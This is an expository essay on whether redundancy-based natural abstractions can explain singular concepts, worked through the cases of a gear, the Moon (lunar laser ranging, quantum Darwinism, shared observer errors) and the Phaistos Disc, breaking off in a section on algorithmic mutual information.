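# Unique objects, one-off events and rare kinds as tests of redundancy-based abstraction

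## The redundancy criterion and the problem of things that occur once

The redundancy criterion is the proposal that a good concept captures information an observer could recover from many separate parts of the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed it as part of his work on natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would form independently because of how the world is structured. Philosophers writing about natural kinds discuss the related question of whether human categories follow divisions in nature or are conventions.

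The redundancy criterion is easiest to state for kind concepts, such as dog or planet, which can apply to many things. There are many dogs, and whatever dogs have in common recurs from one to the next. But people also have singular concepts, which apply to exactly one thing or event, such as the Moon, their own mother or the French Revolution. If redundancy means repetition across members of a kind, singular concepts have none, and some of the most useful and widely shared concepts people have would count as bad ones. Either redundancy can include repetition across something other than members of a kind, or the criterion covers only part of human thought.

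### Pencils and a gear

Wentworth begins *Abstractions as Redundant Information* with the example of pencils. Someone who doesn't know that pencils usually consist of wood around a graphite core can learn this from any of a huge number of pencils, and can then predict what all the others consist of. Each pencil is an instance of the kind, and the information repeats across instances.

Wentworth's other example is a single object, a gear spinning in a gearbox. A patch of its surface a few nanometres across contains a hundred or so atoms. Averaging their velocities around the gear's centre gives a reasonably precise estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, and any patch would work. Whoever knows the rotation speed can predict the average motion of every other patch. The remaining motion of the individual atoms in a patch doesn't help predict the motion of patches far away. So the rotation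 speed is redundant in the same sense as the composition of pencils, except that it is repeated across parts of one object.

Wentworth first made this precise by resampling, which means repeatedly discarding one part's state, redrawing it conditional on the other parts, and seeing which information survives. The two conditions below came later and are easier to check by hand.

"Wood around graphite" describes much of what makes something a pencil, but a gear's rotation speed is only a passing property. Someone could know that speed to ten decimal places without having a concept of that gear as distinct from another turning at the same rate. It is therefore easier to show that a single object has redundant properties than to show that redundancy accounts for the concept of that particular object.

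*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of the programme by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, separates two hypotheses that people sometimes conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that functions of redundant or conserved information describe those abstractions well. Singular concepts challenge the second hypothesis. People in different countries clearly share a concept of the Moon, but it is unclear whether redundancy explains this.

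### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in a model that an observer infers from other things instead of observing directly. The gear's rotation speed is a latent if the observer measures only atoms. The parts are the separate variables across which the observer compares information. They were pencils in one example and patches of metal in the other, but they could also be moments in time or witnesses' reports.

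In *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell use a small art project to explain what a good latent must do. Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from it and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Carol, who has watched Alice draw, wants to predict Bob's picture without remembering more than she needs to. What should she remember?

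If she remembered everything Alice drew, nothing else on Alice's sheet could improve her prediction, but much of what she remembered would be useless, because Alice's purple lines have no connection with Bob's. If she remembered only the green lines in the left half of the sheet, everything in her memory would appear in both pictures, but she couldn't account for the green lines on the right matching too. If she remembered all the green lines and nothing else, she would avoid both problems.

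The two faults correspond to two formal conditions. The mediation condition is that the parts are independent of one another given the latent. For parts X1 and X2 and a latent L:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

Alice's whole picture meets this condition, but half of the green lines do not, because the pictures also share the other half. Mediation accounts for the "all" in Wentworth and Lorell's phrase "all and only", because it requires the latent to contain all the shared information.

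In its strong form, the redundancy condition requires each part by itself to determine the latent, so that L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Half of the green lines now pass, because anyone can read them off either picture, and Alice's whole picture now fails, because nobody can work out her purple lines from Bob's picture. Redundancy accounts for the "only", since it means the latent contains nothing private to one part. A latent that satisfies both conditions, at least approximately, is a natural latent.

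The strong form of redundancy is often too demanding. A single three-legged dog gives a wrong idea of dogs, and a single toss of a biased coin reveals very little about the bias, so Wentworth and Lorell sometimes treat large sets of dogs or tosses as the parts. The weak form requires that an observer could still recover the latent with any one part left out. More latents pass this test, but the resulting theorems are weaker. Even the weak form is awkward for things that occur once, because leaving out the only part leaves nothing from which to recover the latent.

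The choice of parts also needs care, because neighbouring bits of a gear push on each other directly. Their vibrations remain correlated even for someone who knows the rotation speed, so the speed mediates only between bits some distance apart. Wentworth and Lorell therefore pick parts that avoid such local interactions, and they expect many ways of picking them to lead to roughly the same latent. This expectation matters for a concept of an individual object, because two people who divided the object differently and arrived at different latents would have no common concept of it.

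Exact natural latents are rare. The forum writer Haru, in *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), notes that generic probability distributions do not have one, and neither does any Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution apart from degenerate cases. According to the follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), one percent of noise destroys an exact natural latent. In practice, then, the size of the errors is what matters. The usual measure of the redundancy error is H(L | Xi), the number of bits of uncertainty about the latent that remain after seeing part i. The approximate condition requires this number to stay below some small ε for every part.

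### Translation between two agents

One motive for the redundancy criterion comes from language. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways of sorting one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not a dog", yet a person can usually learn the word from one to five examples. Learners must therefore do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. They notice patterns on their own, and since no two learners have met the same dogs, those patterns must be available in any typical sample of dogs, which is roughly the redundancy condition.

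Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem along these lines. Two agents, once more called Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on a way to divide some of what they observe into two observables, X1 and X2, which would typically lie apart in space or time.
- They assign the same probability to every combination of values that X1 and X2 can take.
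- Each agent's latent satisfies the mediation condition, so it explains all of the dependence between X1 and X2.

Beyond this, their latents can differ in any way. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers. She can be certain if and only if her latent is natural, meaning that it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

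To prove this, suppose that Alice's latent is natural. X1 alone determines it, and so does X2 alone, so it is information the two observables share. In Bob's model, everything they share passes through his latent, so his latent must determine Alice's. Conversely, suppose that Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might pick. Bob can pick X1 itself, because X1 and X2 are independent given X1. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's, so the two latents carry the same information.

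The result tolerates small errors. With two observables, if mediation fails by a bits and redundancy by b bits, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The guarantee weakens as the number of observables grows, so it helps to group many small parts into two large ones. The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions and, according to a comment under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, has no comparable tolerance for agents who agree only approximately. This gap matters because no two people have exactly the same expectations about anything.

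None of the three assumptions is about kinds or instances, so the theorem does not rule out singular concepts. X1 and X2 could be two heaps of pencils, two patches of one gear, or the Moon in January and the Moon in June. However, the agents need a probability distribution over the values of X1 and X2, and it is not obvious where they would get one for something with only a single sample.

### Counting carriers

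A simple model makes it possible to put numbers on repetition. Suppose the latent is a number, such as a length, and someone's uncertainty about it before looking has variance T. The number shows up in n carriers. Each carrier equals the latent plus a random error of variance S, the errors are independent of one another, and everything follows a bell curve. In this setting precisions (one divided by the variance) simply add up, so after seeing all n carriers the observer has a variance of 1/(1/T + n/S) left. Dividing by T gives the share of the original uncertainty that remains:

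1 / (1 + nT/S)

The table shows this calculation for T = S, where the error in each carrier is as large as the initial uncertainty. The last column shows the share that remains when one carrier is missing.

| Carriers (n) | Share of uncertainty left | Share left with one carrier missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 1/11 ≈ 9.1% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 100 | 1/101 ≈ 0.99% | 1/100 = 1% |

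The last column shows weak redundancy on a small scale. Losing one carrier barely affects an observer who has a hundred, but it leaves an observer who has only one with no more information than they started with. Mediation holds exactly in every row because the errors are independent by assumption, so the extra carriers improve redundancy rather than mediation.

The ratio T/S matters as much as n does. If S is a hundredth of T, one carrier leaves the same 0.99% as a hundred carriers did in the table. Close study of one specimen can therefore be as accurate as imprecise study of many, but it provides no redundancy because the result still depends entirely on that specimen.

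The formula does not specify what a carrier is. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth considers a stick measured n times with independent, normally distributed errors. As n grows, the average of the measurements approaches the stick's length. The carriers could also be n pencils, each differing slightly from the typical pencil length. The algebra is the same, so the mathematics does not require many instances of a kind. However, knowing the typical pencil length helps an observer predict the length of the next pencil, whereas knowing the stick's length helps predict the next measurement of that same stick.

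The redundancy criterion depends heavily on the carriers' errors being independent. Ten photocopies of one measurement count as one carrier. Someone who has handled a hundred pencils has close to a hundred carriers, but much of what anyone knows about a unique object or event comes from accounts copied from one another, so the number of independent carriers may be far smaller than the number of accounts.

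### Balls and Bluey, dogs and Fido

Gretta Duleba raised the puzzle in her post *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026). She complains that Wentworth and Lorell return to a few favourite examples, such as a volume of gas and the general category of dogs, and are vague about how the mathematics connects to them. She wants a fixed list of concepts on which to try out each new piece of theory, much as programmers run unit tests on software. Her list contains only nouns, including balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, dogs in general and a particular fictitious dog called Fido, oranges, an enclosed volume of ideal gas, monogamy and consciousness. One of her stated aims is to handle the distinction between a category and an instance better.

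Duleba's description of a good concept shows how the puzzle arises, though her post does not try to solve it. In her terms, an agent's concept of a tree binds to reality if the agent can recognise other trees and correctly predict their properties, which requires generalising beyond memorised examples. There are no other examples of Fido, yet his owner makes good predictions about whether he is the one scratching at the door and whether he will eat what is in the bowl. These predictions are about further encounters with the same dog, so if the redundancy criterion applies to Fido at all, something else has to fill the role that other trees fill for the concept of a tree. The existing examples suggest four candidates: parts, times, observers and records.

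The most developed case for parts and times is the wooden chair example in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. Anyone who knows the chair's geometry and the position and orientation of one piece knows roughly where all the other pieces are. Given the position and orientation of the chair, the small vibrations of its pieces are more or less independent, so position and orientation form a natural latent across the chair's parts at a given moment. The geometry is a natural latent across times, because an observer can work it out at any moment and, given the geometry, where the pieces are on one day is independent of where they are on some much later day. Both latents can be found without reference to any other chair, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that together they are, in some sense, what makes the chair a coherent thing.

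This is a promising start, but a chair is an easy case because it is rigid and hardly changes. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for an object that grows, or one whose owners replace it plank by plank. Even for chairs, a second one from the same factory has the same geometry, so the latent across times describes a design that both chairs share, and it is not clear what in the two latents would single out this chair.

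*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* gives an example with two observers of one object instead of two instances. Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners, and each sees only one feed. The room's contents are the intended natural latent, because each observer can determine them alone and they explain why the two feeds agree. This requires only one room on one afternoon. How much additional observers add depends on whether their errors are independent, and people standing in the same corner share the same blind spots. It is unclear whether more observers can make up for this when everyone sees an object from the same side.

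That leaves records, meaning physical traces, memories, images and texts that carry information about a thing or an event. Wentworth's smallest worked example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* consists of a coin toss and a slip of paper marked "H" or "T". The toss happens once, but its result can be read from both the coin and the paper. If the slip is wrong ten percent of the time, the redundancy is only approximate. Records are often the only evidence of a past event, because nobody can go back and inspect another part of the event itself. This raises the question of whether a concept built from records is a concept of the event or of whatever the surviving records have in common.

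All four candidates face an objection that a reader raised against kinds in the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. If "dog" means whatever dogs have in common, one must know which things are dogs before looking for what they share. Likewise, somebody has to sort glimpses of Fido from glimpses of other dogs before finding out what the glimpses of Fido share. The reply in that discussion is that ordinary clustering algorithms are circular in the same way and still work. They start with a guess about which points belong together, estimate the features of each group, use the features to reassign the points, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. In effect, the groups and their features are two unknowns in two different equations, and such a pair of equations typically has only a few solutions.

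The reply is reasonable for dogs as a kind, which differ from cats in many ways at once. How well it applies to an individual depends on how distinctive that individual is. Sightings of the Moon are easy to sort because nothing else in the night sky looks like it. Sightings of two puppies from one litter are harder to sort, and two new balls of the same make may have no visible difference for the algorithm to use.

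## The Moon: one object with many parts, seen at many times by many observers

The Moon is probably the easiest singular concept for the redundancy criterion to handle. It is solid, it keeps the same material and almost the same shape, and billions of people have seen it. If repetition across parts, times and observers cannot replace repetition across members of a kind for the Moon, it probably cannot do so for a person or a revolution.

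### A simulated teacup

Wentworth and Lorell's wooden chair had two latents, one shared by its pieces at a given moment and one shared by different moments. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, they develop the idea with a simulated teacup, where the simulation stores the position and orientation of every particle at every moment. If the cup's small vibrations don't matter, nearly all of this data is redundant, because it would be enough to store the path of one reference particle and where every other particle sits relative to it. They call the path the trajectory and the arrangement of particles the geometry.

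The argument for the geometry is the same as for the chair, but here Wentworth and Lorell state a condition for mediation. The cup must move randomly enough for long enough that nothing about an early moment except the cup's shape helps predict a much later one.

The trajectory replaces the chair's position and orientation, and the parts are the paths of individual particles. An observer can work out the other paths from any one of them, but only if the observer already knows the geometry. Wentworth and Lorell describe the model as a sketch and list several gaps in it.

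The sketch needs only one teacup. The kind "teacup" comes later, when an agent notices that many objects have similar geometries and attaches the word to that cluster. So in this model, individual objects are the simple case, and kinds are built from them.

### What one reflector reveals

The Moon's parts can be spots on its surface, and astronomers have measured how much they can learn about the whole Moon from one spot. Since 1969, observatories have fired short laser pulses at reflectors on the Moon and timed their return. The review *Lunar laser ranging* (2013) reports that a typical pulse contains 3 × 10^17 photons, of which the telescope detects about one in 10^18, so it detects none from most pulses. The American Apollo missions and the Soviet Lunokhod rovers left five reflectors, which four stations were tracking before 2025, according to *NovaMoon* (2026). A sixth, NGLR-1, landed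 in March 2025.

Each measurement is a single number, the distance from the telescope to the reflector. Specifying a rigid body's position and orientation takes six numbers, three for each. *Laser Ranging for Gravitational, Lunar, and Planetary Science* (2007) notes that one station and one reflector cannot determine all six accurately, even though the Earth's rotation changes the angle of view. If a reflector comes a few centimetres closer, the whole Moon may have approached, or it may have turned slightly and carried the reflector towards the telescope. The Moon does turn as seen from Earth, in a slow rocking called libration that can exceed 10 degrees.

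*Laser Ranging to the Lost Lunokhod 1 Reflector* (Murphy, Adelberger and colleagues, 2010) explains that three reflectors are needed to measure the distance to the Moon's centre and two of the three angles that describe its orientation. A single telescope can't measure the third angle with any number of reflectors, because turning the Moon about the line of sight doesn't change their distances. A fourth reflector gives astronomers one more measurement than they would need if the Moon were rigid, so they can use it to check whether it is. The Moon is nearly rigid, but the Earth's gravity raises a tide of about half a metre in the solid rock.

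Strong redundancy therefore fails if each part is the distance to one reflector. It holds for the distance and two angles if each part is a group of three well-spaced reflectors, as it held for large groups of dogs but not for single dogs. Weak redundancy also holds, since astronomers with six working reflectors could still determine the distance and both angles after losing any one of them. In the teacup model, a single particle was enough only because the simulation recorded the particle's orientation as well as its position.

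Murphy and colleagues' paper also shows why the observer needs to know the geometry. For decades astronomers could not find the Lunokhod 1 reflector. They knew the Moon's position very well, but they knew the rover's position on it only to within about 5 kilometres, so they did not know where to aim. In 2010 a spacecraft photographed the rover, which narrowed the search to about 100 metres, and the team detected a laser return on the first favourable night. They then used the other reflectors to work out the Moon's orientation and fixed the lost reflector's position to within a few centimetres, so that it too could be used to measure the Moon's position.

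Astronomers find the Moon's mass by observing how strongly it pulls on other bodies, which shows in their motion. A single measurement of the Moon's distance is not enough to determine its mass, because a heavier Moon could be in the same place. But any long enough period of observation gives the same answer, so the mass is redundant across times. It is not redundant across parts, because the total is a sum over all of them, including those deep inside, and can't be determined by studying one patch of ground.

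The Moon's smallest parts do not even identify it as the Moon. A grain of lunar rock does not show that it belongs to a sphere 1,738 kilometres in radius. In a discussion of natural latents, a reader raised the same problem for dogs, pointing out that the state of one atom is compatible with a dog, a cat or an elephant. The reply accepted that strong redundancy is usually too strict for everyday concepts. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing.

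The reply suggested an intermediate test, such as whether the dog can be recognised from most random samples of 2 percent of its atoms. The simplest version fails because a code can spread information over many parts so that 2 percent of them reveal everything and any smaller sample reveals nothing. Such codes need each part to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting how much a part can hold might solve the problem. The Moon would pass this test easily, since a random 2 percent of its surface patches would trace out the sphere.

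That leaves mediation, which requires that an observer who knows the Moon's position and orientation can learn nothing more about one spot from another. The tide shifts many spots together, but an observer who also knows the Moon's stiffness can calculate the shift, and what remains is small. In the model that Murphy and colleagues used, the shift depends only on the direction and distance of the Earth, the place on the Moon, and two numbers for how easily the Moon deforms. (The Sun adds a similar tide of under 3 millimetres.) If the observer doesn't know the stiffness, errors at different reflectors will be correlated.

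### January and June

The teacup argument relied on random motion, so it is hard to apply across times to the Moon, whose motion is highly regular. Strasberg (2026) uses the Moon to illustrate this difficulty in *Redundant Records of the Past*. The Moon's surroundings pick up many records of its position at every moment, but its positions at different moments are not independent facts. Anyone who knows its state at one time can use Newton's laws to calculate where it was and will be.

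Suppose it takes 60 bits to write down one position. A hundred unrelated positions would take 6,000 bits, but a hundred positions of the Moon can be calculated from one position and one velocity, which take about 120 bits. The Moon's shape alone therefore does not mediate between its positions in January and June. If two people knew its shape equally well but only one also knew its position in January, that person could predict its position in June much better.

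Adding the orbit to the latent restores mediation. Redundancy then requires that an observer can work out the orbit from any one part. A single instant is too short for this because it shows the Moon's position but not its velocity. If each part is a longer period, such as weeks of observation, an observer can estimate both the geometry and the orbit from any one of them. The geometry and orbit together then form an approximate natural latent across times.

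The Moon's orbit is a latent that distinguishes it from any other object of the same shape, because two solid bodies cannot occupy the same place on the same orbit at the same time. The chair's latent did not distinguish it in this way, since two chairs from one factory can have the same geometry.

### Counting copies in scattered light

People usually learn about the Moon by catching a tiny part of the sunlight it reflects. Two people catch different photons yet agree about where the Moon is. Quantum Darwinism, a theory developed by the physicist Wojciech Zurek and colleagues, attributes this kind of agreement to the number of copies of information about itself that an object leaves in its environment.

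Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, define the number of copies as follows. Let H(S) be the number of bits needed to specify the state of a system S, and let I(S:F) be the mutual information between the system and a fragment F of its environment. Allow each fragment to miss a small share δ of the information. Then let f be the smallest fraction of the environment for which

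I(S:F) = (1 − δ) × H(S)

The redundancy is R = 1/f. If a thousandth of the scattered light is enough, the light contains a thousand separate fragments that would each be enough.

This is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents. For non-quantum variables, the uncertainty left after seeing a fragment is H(S) − I(S:F), which here equals δ × H(S). R therefore counts how many separate parts satisfy the approximate redundancy condition when the permitted error ε is δ × H(S). Riedel has pointed out the similarity to Wentworth's work.

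Riedel and Zurek applied the definition to a tiny sphere that could be in either of two places. They found that one microsecond of sunlight imprints the location of a dust grain one micrometre across about 100 million times in the scattered photons. *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021) gives the same rate for δ = 0.1, which means each copy contains 90 percent of the information. The number of copies grows in proportion to time. Requiring 99 percent instead of 90 percent reduces the number of copies by only a little more than half.

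The result depends on the direction of the light. If equally bright light arrived from every side, the photons' directions would already be completely random and could not record where the grain was, so there would be no redundant copies. The Sun lights the Moon from one side, which favours redundancy.

Strasberg doubts that the calculation explains what people see. It assumes an object much smaller than a wavelength of light, and in that case the information lies in tiny shifts of the photons' phase (the timing of their waves), which the human eye cannot detect. Strasberg concludes that observers need redundancy to agree on a fact, but must also be able to read the copies. The objection matters less for the Moon, because a large object's position also shows in patterns of brightness and colour, which eyes and cameras can detect.

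Experiments on the theory use far smaller systems. Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, built one from nine qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. One qubit was the system, four acted as its environment, and four more disturbed that environment. At the setting where the theory predicts perfect copying, any one environment qubit carried almost the full bit of information about the system. Adding a second or third provided no new information. The mutual information rose again only when all four were included, to about 1.83 bits against a theoretical maximum of 2, because the extra quantum correlations exist only between the system and its whole environment.

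The experiment produced four copies, compared with 100 million for the dust grain. The team designed the interactions to make copies, and Strasberg points out that few natural systems interact so tidily. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of what redundant copying looks like, but it does not show how common it is.

Copies matter for shared concepts because they let people agree without consulting one another. *Consensus About Classical Reality in a Quantum Universe* (Touil, Yan and Zurek, 2025) proves a version of this, assuming that a system has left its imprint on separate pieces of a large environment. If two observers' fragments each lack at most 10 percent of the information about the system, the information the fragments share amounts to at least 80 percent of the total. Touil and colleagues caution that two fragments can also share information unrelated to the system.

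### When observers share an error

The formula for n carriers assumed independent errors. Suppose now that each observer's report equals the true value plus a private error of variance S, plus an error of variance C that is the same for everyone. Averaging n reports shrinks the private part to S/n but leaves the shared part as it was. If the initial uncertainty is T, the share that remains is

(C + S/n) / (T + C + S/n)

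The table gives results for T = S, with a shared error a tenth as large as the private one (C = S/10). The last column shows how many observers with independent errors would do equally well.

| Observers | Uncertainty left, independent errors | Uncertainty left, with a shared error | Equivalent number of independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 17% | 5 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 9.9% | 9.1 |
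| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9.2% | 9.9 |

However many people look, together they are never more informative than ten independent observers. In general, the limit is S/C independent observers, so a million people who share a bias can be less informative than a dozen whose biases differ.

Checking for redundancy does not expose an error that all the observers share. Any large group of observers arrives at nearly the same average, and leaving one person out changes almost nothing. But this average is the true value plus the shared error, and the groups' reports are independent of one another given that sum. The natural latent across these observers is therefore where the Moon appears to be, which may differ from where it is. Most people, for example, see the Moon as larger near the horizon than high in the sky, and asking more people would not correct the illusion.

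Lunar ranging shows how scientists look for shared errors. In March 2025 the station at Wettzell in Germany timed 37 single photons returning from the new reflector. *Lunar laser ranging analyses of NGLR-1 data with PEP* (Bargiacchi, Chandler and colleagues, 2026) compared the timings with predictions from a computer model of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The differences drifted together over the session, as they can when the atmosphere changes or the model is slightly off. Subtracting a straight-line drift left a scatter of 2,303 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while subtracting a curved drift instead left 40 picoseconds.

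The team also used the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when successive errors are independent. It was 0.05 with the straight line and 2.12 with the curve. The statistic in effect tests mediation, since it checks whether the measurements still carry information about one another once the model and the drift are known.

A scatter of 40 picoseconds in the round trip corresponds to 6 millimetres of distance, and averaging 37 independent errors of that size leaves about one millimetre. However, subtracting the drift also removes from the scatter any constant error common to all 37 photons. The millimetre therefore measures how closely the photon timings agree, and the error in the distance itself could be larger.

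A more obvious shared limitation is that observers on Earth always see nearly the same side of the Moon. Adding observers didn't help, and nobody saw the far side until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959. People had a good concept of the Moon long before then, so sharing the concept doesn't require knowing the Moon's whole geometry.

### Where the Moon is and what the Moon is

The Moon's position, shape and orbit are all redundant across suitable parts, and many observers can read its position from separate fragments of light. But a latent's value is different from a concept. Someone who has been asleep for a week still knows what the Moon is even though they don't know where it is, because the concept stays the same while the position changes from hour to hour.

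The orbit is more stable, but it has a similar weakness. If a passing star pulled the Moon into a different orbit, people would say that the Moon had moved, not that it had ceased to exist. The orbit is good evidence that two sightings are of the same object, but the concept applies to the object that has the orbit. The concept seems closer to a heading under which people file position, shape, orbit and everything else they learn about that object.

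Wentworth and Lorell have proposed two models of what words refer to. In one, the latent is shared across features of a single object. An observer can see a car's colour on many small areas of its bodywork, or read a tree's genome from many pieces of the tree. In the other, the latent is shared across objects. Mai tais, for example, presumably have some general properties in common, and once a person knows these, examining one mai tai provides no further information about another. Close study of one or a few drinks would be enough to discover these properties.

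They tried the feature-based model on a standard set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers. A clustering program sorted the flowers by four features, such as petal length. They ran it twice from different starting points to represent two agents. Ignoring any one feature lost at most 0.18 bits of information about which cluster a flower belonged to. Someone who knew one run's label for a flower had only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, out of a possible 1.57. This is encouraging, but the two observers share their errors because they are runs of the same program on the same data.

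Wentworth and Lorell later wrote that the two models are not equivalent in general and cannot both be correct and complete. They suggested that latents across objects suit nouns, while latents across features suit adjectives, such as "red".

The Moon doesn't fit this division well. "The Moon" is a noun phrase, but there are no other Moons across which to find a latent. It has many latents across its own features, but those correspond to properties such as being grey or round. A latent across the moons of all planets might explain the kind concept "moon", but it would not explain why people have a separate concept for this one.

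A commenter on Wentworth's annual research update, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), objected that the theory of natural latents lumps together particular rigid bodies and clusters such as "tree", which are importantly different. The commenter added that this distinction is elementary in formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning with logic. In that field, a name typically stands for an individual, while a common noun stands for a property that individuals can have.

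Duleba's follow-up post, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, offers a partial defence by arguing that a particular ball is as much a latent as balls in general are. We observe only patches of colour and sensations of touch, and the brain infers from them that there is one object. This is a good reason to use the same mathematics for both, but it doesn't answer the objection, because latents can still be of different sorts.

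Kinds and individuals differ in how they relate to their parts. The parts for "dog" are dogs, each an example of the kind. A patch of the Moon or a week of its history belongs to the Moon in some other way, since neither is itself a Moon. The redundancy and mediation conditions don't capture this difference, so a theory that used only those two conditions could find the shared information correctly without determining whether it had found an individual or a kind.

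### Who grouped the sightings?

Every calculation so far has assumed that all the observations were of one Moon. Someone had to group the sightings first, so the circularity objection that a reader raised about dogs applies here too.

Wentworth's reply compared concepts with clustering algorithms. For the Moon, one of the two equations groups the sightings that belong together, given an orbit, and the other gives the orbit that best fits those sightings. The definition would be truly circular only if the second equation just restated the first, because then any answer would work. These equations are different, and together they leave few possible answers.

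Clustering sightings can produce a stable answer with the wrong number of individuals. Early Greek observers had separate names for Venus in the morning and Venus in the evening, and each group of sightings was consistent. Merging the groups required evidence about the planet's path between its morning and evening appearances.

Another reader replied that the clustering argument only moves the problem to the choice of properties. There are endlessly many properties by which to compare things, and people know to compare dogs by fur, bark and genome because they already know what dogs are like. An observer who sorted sightings of the Moon by the shape of the bright area would put crescents in one group and full discs in another, as if they were different objects. Sorting by surface markings or by path across the sky would put all the sightings in a single group.

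Wentworth agreed that the choice of properties is a separate question. He and Lorell propose looking for clusters that stay the same under many different choices. Clustering by markings, path or apparent size yields one Moon, but clustering by the shape of the bright area does not. This approach is reasonable, though an observer still needs a starting list of properties before checking whether most of them give the same clusters.

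For physical objects, Wentworth and Lorell start from the more basic assumption that different agents agree about which things are near one another in space and time. This assumption helps more with the Moon than with dogs, because the Moon's parts are in one place and its path is unbroken. An observer who knows nothing about craters can still notice that the bright thing in the sky now is very close to where the bright thing was a minute ago.

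Nearness does not fully determine where one object ends and the next begins. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their teacup model handles only a single rigid body. With several bodies, "the geometry" would be one variable describing all of them together. The Earth and the Moon also orbit the Sun together, so on that scale the position of one is a good predictor of the position of the other.

Tides change the distances between the Moon's reflectors by less than a metre, while the distance between the Earth and the Moon varies by about 40,000 kilometres over a typical month. An observer looking for sets of parts that keep a fixed arrangement would therefore identify the Moon as separate from the Earth, but only after watching both for some time.

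## The Phaistos Disc: shared information when there is only one sample

The Phaistos Disc is a fired clay disc from Bronze Age Crete, about 16 centimetres across, with a spiral of small pictorial signs on each face. Its maker pressed the signs into the soft clay with stamps. The Italian archaeologist Luigi Pernier found it in 1908, and nobody has since found another substantial text in the same script. In *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026) count 242 impressions, one of them damaged, and 45 different signs. Lines scored into the clay divide the impressions into 61 groups.

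As a solid object, the disc is no harder for the redundancy criterion than the Moon, but its inscription is. Astronomers can keep observing the Moon and checking their predictions, so they have many observations from which to estimate probabilities. Looking at the inscription again only gives the same signs. Natural latents are defined by a probability distribution, and with a single inscription it isn't clear what that distribution describes.

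### How certainty removes shared information

The mutual information between two parts is

I(X1; X2) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1, X2)

where H is the number of bits of uncertainty, averaged over a probability distribution.

Suppose someone who has never measured the disc thinks its diameter is a whole number of centimetres from 13 to 20, with all eight values equally likely. Their uncertainty is then 3 bits. Let X1 be the diameter of the front face and X2 the diameter of the back. The two are equal, so measuring one face also gives the diameter of the other. The uncertainty about the pair is therefore also 3 bits, and the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits.

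Now the person measures the disc and finds that it is 16 centimetres across. All three uncertainties drop to zero, and so does the mutual information, even though the disc hasn't changed and its faces still match. Estimating the distribution from the sample has the same effect, because there is only one known Phaistos Disc and the estimate gives its width a probability of 1.

This result is awkward for a theory of concepts. People usually improve their concept of a thing by learning more about it, but here learning everything about the diameter leaves nothing for the concept to capture.

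### Redundancy relative to a prior

One solution is to let the distribution describe an agent's uncertainty instead of how often something happens. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence. The two faces share 3 bits relative to the prior of someone who hasn't measured them, and someone who has measured them can still use that prior to calculate what the faces share. Redundancy then depends on both the object and the prior.

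Two people who want a common concept must therefore agree about more than the object. The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* requires them to divide it into the same parts and assign the same probability to every combination of values the parts could take. This is hard to achieve for the disc, because someone who expects a hymn with a refrain will give repeated passages a much higher probability than someone who expects a list of goods.

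Wentworth and Lorell found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that a small disagreement can have large effects. To adapt their example, suppose each face of a disc holds a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the second face copies the first, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion.

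Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit text, since she expects to be able to read it off either face. Bob's is empty, because he expects the faces to have nothing in common. Both latents satisfy mediation and redundancy to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's and Bob's distributions differ by only about 50 bits on the usual measure, which is the average amount of evidence it takes to tell two distributions apart, but their latents differ by a million bits.

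Readers of the post disagreed about whether this is a flaw. One argued that a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists model the brain, so a few bits of evidence should sometimes change a person's concepts completely. Another replied that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the world, and that the fault may lie in the measure of distance. Wentworth and Lorell later showed that latents built by resampling stay close when the distributions are close, but their guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, and they call it mediocre.

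### Information in a single string

The other solution does not use probabilities. The algorithmic information in a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros contains very little algorithmic information, because a short program can print it. A string of random coin tosses contains about one bit per toss, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

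Replacing H with K in the formula for mutual information gives the information that two strings have in common:

K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

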